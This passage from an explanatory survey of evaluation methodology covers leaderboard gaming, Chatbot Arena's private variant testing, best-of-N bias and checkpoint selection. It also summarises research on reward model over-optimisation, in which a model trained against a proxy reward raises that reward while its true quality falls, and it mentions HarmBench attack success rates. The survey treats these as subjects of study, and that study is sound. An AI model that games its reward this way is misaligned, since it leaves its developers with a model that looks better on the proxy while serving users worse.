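In the invented example, suppose D's developer trains only on logic. A then has 14 wins and D has 3. The developer then enters slightly worse copies of D that rank directly below it on every task. Each copy gives D five more wins but gives A only four, because A no longer beats D or its copies on logic. Twelve copies put D ahead by 63 wins to 62, which saves the developer from training on three more tasks. If the leaderboard ranked models by average score, the copies would not help, and D would still be more than seven points behind A.

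How much this matters depends on who can enter models. A dozen copies would be hard to get onto HELM, but the Open LLM Leaderboard accepted uploads from the public, and its 4,507 entries came from only 718 accounts. So variants of one model were common on the benchmark where mean win rate appeared most robust. Lifting a model from far down such a large leaderboard might take thousands of copies, but a close contender would need fewer. When anyone can enter, a developer can also submit many variants and publicise only the best.

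Stanford's HELM Capabilities leaderboard switched from mean win rate to average score in March 2025. According to Gordienko and colleagues, its maintainers objected that mean win rate depends on which models are included and is sensitive to tiny differences in score. After the switch, adding models could no longer change how the existing ones ranked against each other. But the switch also made training on a few tests more effective, if developers can get near-perfect scores by training on the questions.

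Pairwise majority is a reasonable compromise for leaderboards with open entry. It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and among the top quarter on MMLU, a developer had to train on 18 subjects to rank first, close to the 21 needed under mean win rate. Pairwise majority can usually produce cycles, but these did not affect first place on either benchmark because each had a Condorcet winner.

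### Near-duplicate metrics

Whoever chooses the metrics can change which model wins without any training. On Human Aging, adding a second accuracy metric changed the winner. Four of the six HELM metrics that Gordienko and colleagues used in *Beyond Arrow* measure accuracy. When all four rank one model above another, that model wins the majority vote regardless of response time and answer length.

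The accuracy metrics agree very often. Gordienko and colleagues formed 415 combinations, each containing a set of models and three or four of the accuracy metrics. In 329 of them, no two metrics disagreed about more than one pair of models on any of the 57 subjects. The extra accuracy metrics therefore add very little information, but they give accuracy four votes, while response time and answer length have one each.

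Rofin and colleagues' two-step procedure corrects for this by giving each group of similar metrics one vote, but the result depends on the grouping. With six equal votes, accuracy has 67% of the weight. Its share falls to 33% if accuracy, time and length form three groups, and to 50% if time and length form a single efficiency group. All three choices are defensible, so the evaluator should fix the groups before seeing which model would win under each.

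*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) replaces groups with a measure of distance between tasks. Tasks close together share weight, and every task keeps some. The weighting must also give near-identical tasks nearly equal weights, change only slightly when a task changes slightly, and leave distant tasks' weights almost unchanged when a near-copy is added.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that it is too strict to require a cluster's total weight, and the split within it, to stay nearly the same whenever a near-copy joins. For example, half the weight might go to a tight cluster of three tasks and half to a single task far away. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, those two should get an eighth of the total weight each, and the third task in the cluster should get a quarter. But as the whole cluster shrinks, all three tasks become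 nearly identical, and one still has twice the weight of each of the others. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore let weight move within a cluster, and prove that suitable weights exist when the tasks are points in ordinary space.

The method makes it harder to gain votes by copying a test, but the evaluator has to supply the distances between tests. An evaluator who wants accuracy to count for more could choose a distance measure that places different accuracy tests far apart.

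### Choosing a smaller set of metrics

Running every metric is expensive, so evaluators often publish a "lite" benchmark with fewer tasks. Even when their motives are honest, this can favour models that do well on the tasks that remain. If metrics are treated as voters, leaving some out is another way of controlling an election by changing who votes. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia and colleagues define two standards for selecting metrics fairly.

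The first, positional representation, prevents a selection from ignoring a model's good results. Let N(a, r) be the number of metrics in the full set that rank model a in the top r places, and K(a, r) the number in the selection. For a chosen group size g, the selection must satisfy

K(a, r) ≥ N(a, r)/g, rounded down,

for every model and every r. With 100 metrics and a group size of 10, a model that comes first on 23 metrics must come first on at least two in the selection. If it is in the top two on 76 metrics, it must be in the top two on at least seven.

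This standard doesn't stop a selection from flattering a model, because there is no upper limit. Positional proportionality adds one. If the full set has n metrics and the selection has k, then

|N(a, r)/n − K(a, r)/k| ≤ ε

for every model and every r, where ε is the permitted error. If 20% of all metrics rank a model first and ε is 0.04, then between 16% and 24% of the selected metrics must do so.

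Positional representation needs at least n/g metrics, rounded down, and sometimes more. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with four metrics and a group size of two, in which every pair of metrics places some model high that the other two place low. If only two metrics are selected, a model that only the other two place high goes unrepresented, so three are necessary. For larger problems, they give a fast method that divides each model's high placings into groups of g, then repeatedly picks the metric that represents the most groups not yet covered. With m models, it selects at most on the order of (n/g) × log m metrics, and in the worst case no method can do much better.

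For positional proportionality, (1/ε²) × log(2m) metrics are always enough, where m is the number of models and ε is the allowed error. As in an opinion poll, this number does not depend on the size of the full set. The guarantee is often too weak to help for real benchmarks. With 120 models and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 550 metrics, but the part of BIG-bench that Procaccia and colleagues studied has only 141.

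A proportional selection also keeps each model's mean win rate within ε of its rate on the full set, so two models can change places only if their original rates differed by at most 2ε. When ε is 0.1, models up to 20 percentage points apart could still change places, and many neighbouring models on a leaderboard are closer than that.

Procaccia and colleagues compared their selections with three that organisations already use.

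| Full set | Metrics | Existing selection | Models or hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | 141 | 24 | 120 models |
| HELM Classic | 34 | 7 | 67 models |
| US hospital safety measures | 50 | 12 | 282 Californian hospitals |

In all three cases, the fast method found a selection that was smaller than the existing one and met a stricter standard of positional representation. An exact search did the same for positional proportionality. Adding fewer than five measures to the existing hospital selection also made it much more proportional.

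These comparisons favour the new selections, because Procaccia and colleagues chose and judged them by the same standards, using the same models and hospitals. The organisations also had other aims, such as choosing measures that people can understand. It is unclear how well a selection would represent later models, so Procaccia and colleagues recommend recomputing it from time to time.

Neither standard corrects bias in the full set of metrics. A proportional selection of three from HELM's six metrics would contain two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, so accuracy would keep two-thirds of the vote. Procaccia and colleagues also let evaluators define groups, such as languages or levels of difficulty, that the selection must represent. But larger groups are guaranteed more places, so a group with too many metrics is still overrepresented. Evaluators should therefore deal with near-duplicates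 before selecting metrics.

A smaller public benchmark is easier to rig by training on it. Under pairwise majority, 12 tasks are always enough to at least tie for first place on a 24-task selection from BIG-bench, compared with 71 on the full set of 141. Keeping the selection secret until developers have submitted their models would make those 12 tasks harder to target.

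## Submitting many private variants to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking the public which of two answers is better. Before releasing a model, some developers privately tested many versions of it there and published the score of only one. This can reveal the version voters really prefer, but it can also pick a version that was lucky. Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but a developer with many private tests still has an advantage over one without them.

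### From votes to a ranking

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 as a university project, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to these votes and reports them on an Elo-like scale. The scores account for the strength of each model's opponents, whereas counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak ones.

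The site draws some pairs of models more often than others, so it divides each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair to keep common pairs from dominating the result. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that score clearly higher, so models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a rank.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the project's original paper, also proposed choosing pairs of models to reduce uncertainty in the ranking as fast as possible. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that the site did this.

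### Twenty-seven variants before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues tried to count the private tests. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles from the site and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta in the period leading up to its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. These counts are estimates, because a model's answer about who trained it is sometimes wrong, and the researchers could not trace 14 other private models.

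They also submitted their own models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise and, as LMArena pointed out, unsurprising, because their confidence intervals extend about 20 points either side. But a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained from it. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is probably partly real, since it is about 2.2 standard errors if the intervals are 95% intervals.

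### How far the best of N overshoots

Suppose a developer submits N equally good variants, and each one's score is its true quality plus an independent error. If a single variant scores at most x with probability F(x), the best of them scores at most x with probability F(x)^N. That is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1, so the best score tends to be higher than a single variant's score. Singh and colleagues prove that the expected best score is higher than the expected score of a single variant if N is at least two and the scores vary.

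The excess depends on N and the standard error. The table assumes normally distributed errors and converts the excess to Arena points using a standard error of 347/√n, which is roughly right for a model with n votes against equally strong opponents and no ties.

| Variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Points with 1,000 votes each | Points with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
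| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

With 27 equally good variants, the published score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Going from 27 to 50 adds little, because the excess grows more slowly as the number of variants increases.

In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found much larger gains. Their paper puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena's organisers objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores differed. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they reported negligible differences when they simulated 50 identical submissions. They put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. The table ignores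 ties, which would lower its figure a little.

LMArena is right that luck alone produces only a modest gain. But variants differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer brings a real improvement too. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points. The winner would score about 45 points above the average variant, of which about 36 would be real and 9 luck. The proof that the best score is higher would hold even if every score were exactly right, so it doesn't show how much of the gain is luck.

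LMArena considers the real part a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But it is a problem for anyone comparing developers, because a developer with 27 private tests can release the variant voters liked most, while one with a single test has to guess which variant they would prefer. Singh and colleagues also simulated this case and found that the weaker family of models could outrank the stronger one.

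### Retesting the winner

The part of the score that came from luck disappears if the developer picks a variant and then scores it only on votes cast after the choice. The errors in those votes had no influence on which variant won, so they are as likely to lower its score as to raise it. The developer has to publish the new score whatever it is, because choosing again among retested variants would bring the bias back.

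Adding fresh votes to the old ones removes the bias more slowly than using only the fresh votes. If 27 equally good variants each received 2,000 votes, the winner's score would be about 16 points too high. Collecting another 2,000 votes on the winner would reduce the average error to about 8 points if the old votes still counted, and to zero if they were discarded.

In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the model's score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The "preliminary" label that came into use in September 2025 is broader and, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, applies to any model tested anonymously and then released, until it has enough fresh votes.

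Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, doesn't give a number for "enough" or state whether the earlier votes still count. Arena can drop them. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards, but gave no reason.

Developers may still test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had called for Arena to publish every private score and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Publishing even the number of variants would help readers estimate how much luck may have raised a developer's published score.

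The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy, while LMArena pointed to rules that LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, had published in March 2024. Those rules limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. LMArena maintained that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, but it also promised to say so explicitly in future, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

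Singh and colleagues warned that the version of a model on the leaderboard might differ from the one available to the public. Developers who list a model through Arena's early-release route must now also confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

### Private tests also supply data

A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt users send to that model, so submitting more variants gives it more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined.

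LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from other open models. The two categories add up to 38.6%.

To test whether Arena data help, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, varying only the share of training data that came from there. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

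| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score did not improve. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a model instead of human votes to judge answers, so the experiment doesn't measure any gain on the Arena itself. This is a fair objection to the headline figure of 112%, but the experiment still shows that training on one site's prompts can improve results on similar prompts without a general improvement. Repeated prompts would make such gains easier to achieve. In Cohere's data, 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word the next month.

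The site can also distort the ranking by treating models unequally when it retires them. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the site officially listed 47 as retired. Bradley–Terry can use shared opponents to compare models that never faced each other, but only if the kinds of prompts stay much the same. Otherwise a retired model keeps a score based on old prompts. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through a shift from one kind of task to another changed the order of the rest. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

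### The same bias among reward variants

Research teams face the best-of-N bias whenever they train variants of a model with different rewards and report the variant that scores highest. On the coding test HumanEval, a single score has a standard error of about 4 points. If ten variants were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 6 points too high on average.

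In practice the variants answer the same 164 questions, so their errors are partly correlated. An unusually easy set of questions raises every variant's score, so it doesn't help one variant beat the others. If the correlation between the errors were 0.75, the bias would fall by half, to about 3 points, which is still as large as many improvements that research papers report.

The remedy is again to choose first and then measure the winner on a test that played no part in the choice. Running it again on the same questions isn't enough, because it may have won only because it happened to do well on those questions. To claim that the reward is better, and not just this one trained model, the team also has to retrain with new random seeds. It can also report how many variants it tried, which takes almost no effort.

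### The Ladder

Fresh tests eventually run out, so people reuse old ones. Machine learning competitions, for example, score hundreds of submissions on the same hidden answers, and participants use each score to plan their next attempt. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much these scores can reveal about the hidden answers, even to an attacker with no skill at the task. On a test with yes-or-no answers, the attacker submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each question.

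Each kept set is slightly better than chance on the hidden answers, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 400 random submissions and 4,000 hidden answers, the combined set would get about 57% of the hidden answers right, but only 50% on new questions.

The Ladder limits what participants can learn from their scores. It works with error rates, so lower is better, and the organiser first chooses a step size, such as one percentage point. For each submission, the organiser then does the following:

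1. Calculate the error rate on the hidden answers.
2. Compare it with the participant's best published error rate.
3. If the new rate is lower by more than one step, round it to the nearest step and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Suppose a participant's submissions have error rates of 25.0%, 24.6%, 23.8%, 23.1% and 22.6%. With a step of one point, the published rates are 25%, 25%, 24%, 24% and 23%. The participant can't tell whether the second attempt was slightly better than the first or much worse, so the small differences the attack relies on stay hidden.

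The proof that this works counts the possible histories of published scores. With a step of one point, the published rate can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. Few improvements mean few possible histories, and so few submissions that the participant could ever have been led to make. A large enough test measures all of those accurately at once. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the error in the best published score is at most of the order of

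(log(kn) / n)^(1/3),

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden answers. Under the usual system, which publishes every score almost exactly, the attack produces an error of the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with k.

They also give a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, publishing a new score only if the improvement is larger than its estimated standard error. They ran it on 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and the top ten hardly changed. That contest had shown little sign of overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition. The evidence that it prevents cheating comes from the simulated attack, where its scores stayed close to the true ones.

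The Ladder doesn't remove the best-of-N bias, because a variant that by luck beats the previous best score by more than a step still sets the record. Blum and Hardt prove that no method using the same data can get the error below the order of √(log k / n), even if the participant chooses every submission in advance. The best-of-N bias grows at the same rate, so only new data can remove it.

The Ladder's protection also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If Arena used a Ladder, it would therefore have to keep one record per developer. If each of Meta's 27 variants had its own record, Meta could still compare them all.

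### When voters want different things

Accurate scores can still serve some users badly, because Bradley–Terry treats all votes as if they came from one typical person. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* gives an example with six models and two groups of users.

| Share of users | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 40% | F, E, D, C, B, A |

Votes between any two models split 60 to 40 in favour of the larger group's choice, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, F. A user who tries the top three gets A, B and C, which are the three worst models for 40% of users.

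A condition called local stability rules this out. The top k models are locally stable if, for each model outside them, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k. A ranking is locally stable if this holds for every k. Here, 40% of users prefer F to each of A, B and C, more than the permitted third. Moving F to second place makes the whole ranking locally stable, because each group's favourite is then in the top two.

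The paper also describes a population with ten different rankings in which every pair of models has the same 60–40 split, but every user's favourite is A, B or C. The original top three would suit everyone in this population. Bradley–Terry gives the same result for both populations, as do the Borda count, the Kemeny ranking and maximal lotteries, because they all use only the totals for each pair. To distinguish the populations, a leaderboard needs a record of which votes came from the same person.

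In the paper's method, each user therefore makes several comparisons. The method picks a few models that represent many users well, sets those users aside, and repeats the process for the rest. The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k.

The theoretical guarantee is weak. For a single group of k models, it allows the share of users who prefer some outside model to reach about 16 times the 1/k limit, so everyone could be dissatisfied when k is 16 or less. The method did much better in simulations.

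One of these used LMArena data on the 20 highest-ranked models. The researchers calculated a Bradley–Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then simulated users whose preferences varied randomly around these rankings. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation it did so only for the top five, and with high variation it never did. Two versions of the new method were stable in every case.

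The simulation shows that categories differ enough to cause the problem. It doesn't show how many real users are badly served, because it assigns each user to one category, while a real person may want help with both code and poetry. Users who know what they need can also check a narrower ranking. In November 2025 Arena added eight leaderboards for occupational fields, including law and medicine.

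Local stability doesn't help in choosing a single model, because when k is 1, the limit is 100% of users and every model passes. A developer can use the condition to choose several models to offer side by side, but if everyone will get the same model, the developer still has to decide whose preferences count for more.

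## Choosing a checkpoint from one training run

A single training run can produce dozens of checkpoints, but the developer usually releases only one. The simplest rule is to keep the last. Some developers instead keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts reference answers held out of training. Others test each checkpoint on held-out questions and keep the one that scores best. Some combine these rules. For Paritok-4B, tests on real workloads took priority over text overlap.

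Developers can also stop a run early. The rule in *EvalStop* (2026) ends training when the model's score on a test of its actual performance falls several times in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint so far. In a simulator, the rule stopped 1.5% of healthy runs too soon. Stopping early saves computing power, but the developer never finds out whether the score would have recovered.

### When more training makes a model worse

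The last checkpoint is a bad choice if the run has over-optimised its reward, meaning that the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in GPT-3-generation models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

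The proxy score kept rising under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose and then fell under both methods.

To describe the curves, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of a model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score's gain over the starting model was close to

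R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy, and larger proxies gave a smaller β and a higher peak. Each curve has exactly one peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. In these runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so if the gold score peaked at step 200, the model would be no better than the starting model by about step 540.

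The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Random errors in the proxy don't easily explain the fall. If they were independent of quality and normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early, and didn't raise the gold score reached at a given distance.

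Later work found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods' results, using GPT-4 to judge quality. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which a language model grades answers against a list of criteria. On medical questions, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

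This rise and fall doesn't always happen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls it inevitable for a broad class of methods that, like best-of-n, choose among a model's answers. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the same analysis also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, or decline followed by improvement, depending on the conditions. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no harm.

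How far to optimise also depends on how much data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain that grows as

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimisation can't help, and each tenfold increase in data justifies only a fixed increase in K. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score followed √(log M) closely, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the gold model, which a developer working with real people doesn't have. The developer has to find the peak with other metrics, and these may disagree.

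### The median peak

Checkpoints from one run are ordered by training time. The metrics' rankings of them are single-peaked in that order if each metric either rises to one peak and then falls or rises throughout. If the number of metrics is also odd and there are no ties, then by Black's theorem the checkpoint at the median peak is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other checkpoint on a majority of metrics.

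An invented run has five checkpoints and three metrics, which peak at the second, third and fourth checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | User test | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 51.7 |
| 2 | 70 | 56 | 51 | 59.0 |
| 3 | 66 | 60 | 52 | 59.3 |
| 4 | 58 | 58 | 70 | 62.0 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | 64 | 55.3 |

The median peak is at checkpoint 3, which beats both earlier checkpoints on coding and mathematics, and both later ones on the user test and coding. But checkpoint 4 has the highest average because of its 18-point lead in mathematics. A developer who cares a lot about mathematics might reasonably choose checkpoint 4.

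The median peak has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how often the developer saves checkpoints late in the run. Suppose the developer saved two more checkpoints just after checkpoint 5, each slightly worse than the one before on every test. Checkpoint 3 would still beat all the others. Under the Borda count, however, its lead of 9 points to 8 over checkpoint 4 would become a deficit of 13 to 14.

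The median is less useful if most of the metrics are closely related to the training reward. If two such metrics are still rising at the end of the run and one independent test peaked early, the median peak is the last checkpoint, which is the most over-optimised model of the run.

### When a curve has two peaks

Small errors in the scores can break the single-peaked pattern. Suppose checkpoint 3 scored 50 in mathematics instead of 52. The mathematics curve would then dip and rise again, and the majorities would form a cycle. Checkpoint 2 would beat 3 on the user test and mathematics, 3 would beat 4 on the user test and coding, and 4 would beat 2 on coding and mathematics. The Borda count would give all three 8 points. On a test with 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 2-point error is common.

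Some dips do not affect which checkpoint wins. If checkpoint 5 scored 59 on the user test, that curve would also rise again at the end, but checkpoint 3 would still win every comparison. Dips do the most harm when neighbouring checkpoints are close in quality, as they often are late in a run. To reduce this problem, a developer can average each metric over neighbouring checkpoints before looking for its peak, or compare fewer checkpoints, spaced further apart. If the second rise is real, neither method helps, and the developer has to check for a Condorcet winner directly and, if there is none, choose from a shortlist.

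### How much selection gains in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate worked examples. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) asked how much validation data a developer needs to choose well among the checkpoints of one such run. The choice seemed to matter, because the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run differed by 3.5 points on the test.

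They compared three rules for choosing a checkpoint with simply keeping the last one. The first rule picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and the second picks the one with the best score on validation questions. The third, checkpoint agreement, works without an answer key. The checkpoints vote on the answer to each question, and the rule picks the checkpoint that most often gives the most popular answer.

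More validation data helped a little. Across 60 runs on mathematics, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to just over 300 raised the test accuracy of the chosen checkpoint by 0.32 points under the best-score rule and 0.29 points under checkpoint agreement. Across 12 new runs on common-sense questions, increasing it from 32 to 1,024 raised accuracy by 0.87 and 0.27 points, respectively. The table shows the gain over the last checkpoint when all the validation data is used, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

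| Rule | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Best validation score | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss gave worse results than using the last checkpoint. The other two rules clearly beat validation loss but may not have beaten the last checkpoint, and the intervals allow for an average gain over it of less than 0.4 points. Individual set-ups varied more. In mathematics, the best-score rule did better than the last checkpoint in 9 combinations of model and training method and worse in 10.

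Chang and colleagues also show that this is easy to miss. They picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half of the test questions, where it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points. On the other half it led by 0.05 points, so nearly all the apparent gain was best-of-N bias.

These results cover short runs on small datasets, and validation loss may do better elsewhere. Chang and colleagues cite *Don't stop me now* (2026) as evidence for using validation loss with smaller classifiers. The last checkpoint is a much worse default in long reinforcement learning runs. In Yang and colleagues' largest science run, the score given by the stronger judge at step 600 was 21.5 points below its peak.

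### How the checkpoint rule changes comparisons of methods

Yang and colleagues tested a remedy for over-optimisation that drops a random share of the grading criteria at each training step. Its benefit depends heavily on which checkpoints you compare. These are the stronger judge's scores for their 4-billion-parameter model on science questions.

| Training | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 400–600 |
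|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| About 30% dropped | 62.6 | 47.0 |
| About 50% dropped | 63.4 | 43.7 |

Dropping 30% of the criteria ranks last of the three methods by best checkpoint but first by late average. The gaps between the best-checkpoint scores in the first column are small enough to be noise, so the methods are best treated as tied at their peaks. A developer who can afford regular checks by the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much as the training judge, could stop near the peak and would gain little from dropping criteria. A developer who trains for a fixed 600 steps would gain several points from dropping them.

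Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, found that a comparison of intrusion detectors also depended on which checkpoints were used. These detectors look for attacks in records of a computer's processes, files and network connections. They trained ten with a graph neural network, which uses the links between these items, and ten with a simpler linear model. The graph network had a large advantage when they used each detector's checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. When they used each detector's last checkpoint, the averages were close and slightly favoured the linear model. For six of the ten linear detectors, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was the first one available. A software fault had also given the linear model information it wasn't meant to have, so this comparison doesn't show which design is better.

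A larger comparison used corrected software and 40 trained copies of each detector. It scored them from 0 to 1 on how many attacks they found at different levels of precision.

| Dataset and detector | Checkpoint chosen with test labels | Last checkpoint | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS, graph network | 0.526 | 0.280 | 0.297 |
| CADETS, linear | 0.334 | 0.179 | 0.168 |
| THEIA, graph network | 0.565 | 0.274 | 0.277 |
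| THEIA, linear | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.447 |

Some released programs choose checkpoints using the test labels, as in the first column of scores. Without those labels, scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33. The detectors kept the same order on both datasets, but the graph network's lead on CADETS shrank from 0.19 to 0.10. Moon and colleagues also chose each copy's checkpoint using the average test scores of the other 39 copies, and the results were close to those for the last checkpoint. The gain therefore came mostly from finding a different good checkpoint for each copy, which nobody could have done this way without the test labels.

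Different training methods sometimes need different rules for choosing a checkpoint. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, compared two ways of training on the same 251,334 moral judgements. ReSO adjusts a model's internal representations so that actions people judge alike are represented alike. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the approved answers. The researchers chose ReSO checkpoints by how well the representations matched human judgements and DPO checkpoints by accuracy on held-back preferences. They also recorded each method's score on the other's metric. The match to human judgements hardly changed during DPO training, so choosing DPO checkpoints by it would have been close to choosing at random.

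Different selection rules make it harder to tell whether a difference in results comes from training or selection. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the chosen checkpoints on nine benchmarks that weren't used to choose them. On HarmBench, which measures how often attacks get a model to comply with harmful requests, attacks on the chosen 8-billion-parameter checkpoints succeeded 14.7% of the time after ReSO and 37.6% after DPO. When the researchers tracked this rate during training, it ended at 17.8% for ReSO and 36.6% for DPO. ReSO's lowest rate, earlier in the run, was 15.1%, so selection may explain a few points of the gap but not most of it.

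The selection rule also affected the control, which repeated ReSO with shuffled labels. The control's match to human judgements rose briefly early in training, then fell, and the rule picked the checkpoint where the match was highest. The control therefore kept some of the structure it was supposed to lack, and it improved about a fifth as much as ReSO on HarmBench.

Comparing training methods therefore also means comparing the rules used to choose their checkpoints. Moon and colleagues recommend declaring the rule, and the data it may use, before testing. Also reporting the last checkpoint's score would let readers judge how much the selection contributed.

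Researchers who depart from their selection rule can at least disclose it. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the researchers split 100 prompts in half 200 times, picked the best checkpoint on one half each time, and compared the most frequent choice with the checkpoint they had reported. The two matched in six of seven settings. In the seventh, the most frequent choice was step 125, picked in 156 of the 200 splits, but the paper reports step 25 and discloses the mismatch. Step 25 scored lower on the selection test, 0.81 against 0.91, so the departure probably didn't make the method look better.

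## Choosing and combining reward models

Developers have to choose a reward before training, which in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means picking a reward model. Training a language model on every candidate would take a lot of compute, so developers compare reward models on benchmarks of answers of known quality. A reward model's accuracy is the share of cases in which it scores the better answer higher. This accuracy is a proxy for the quality of the language model trained on it, and the more accurate reward model may not produce the better language model.

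### Benchmark accuracy and the trained model

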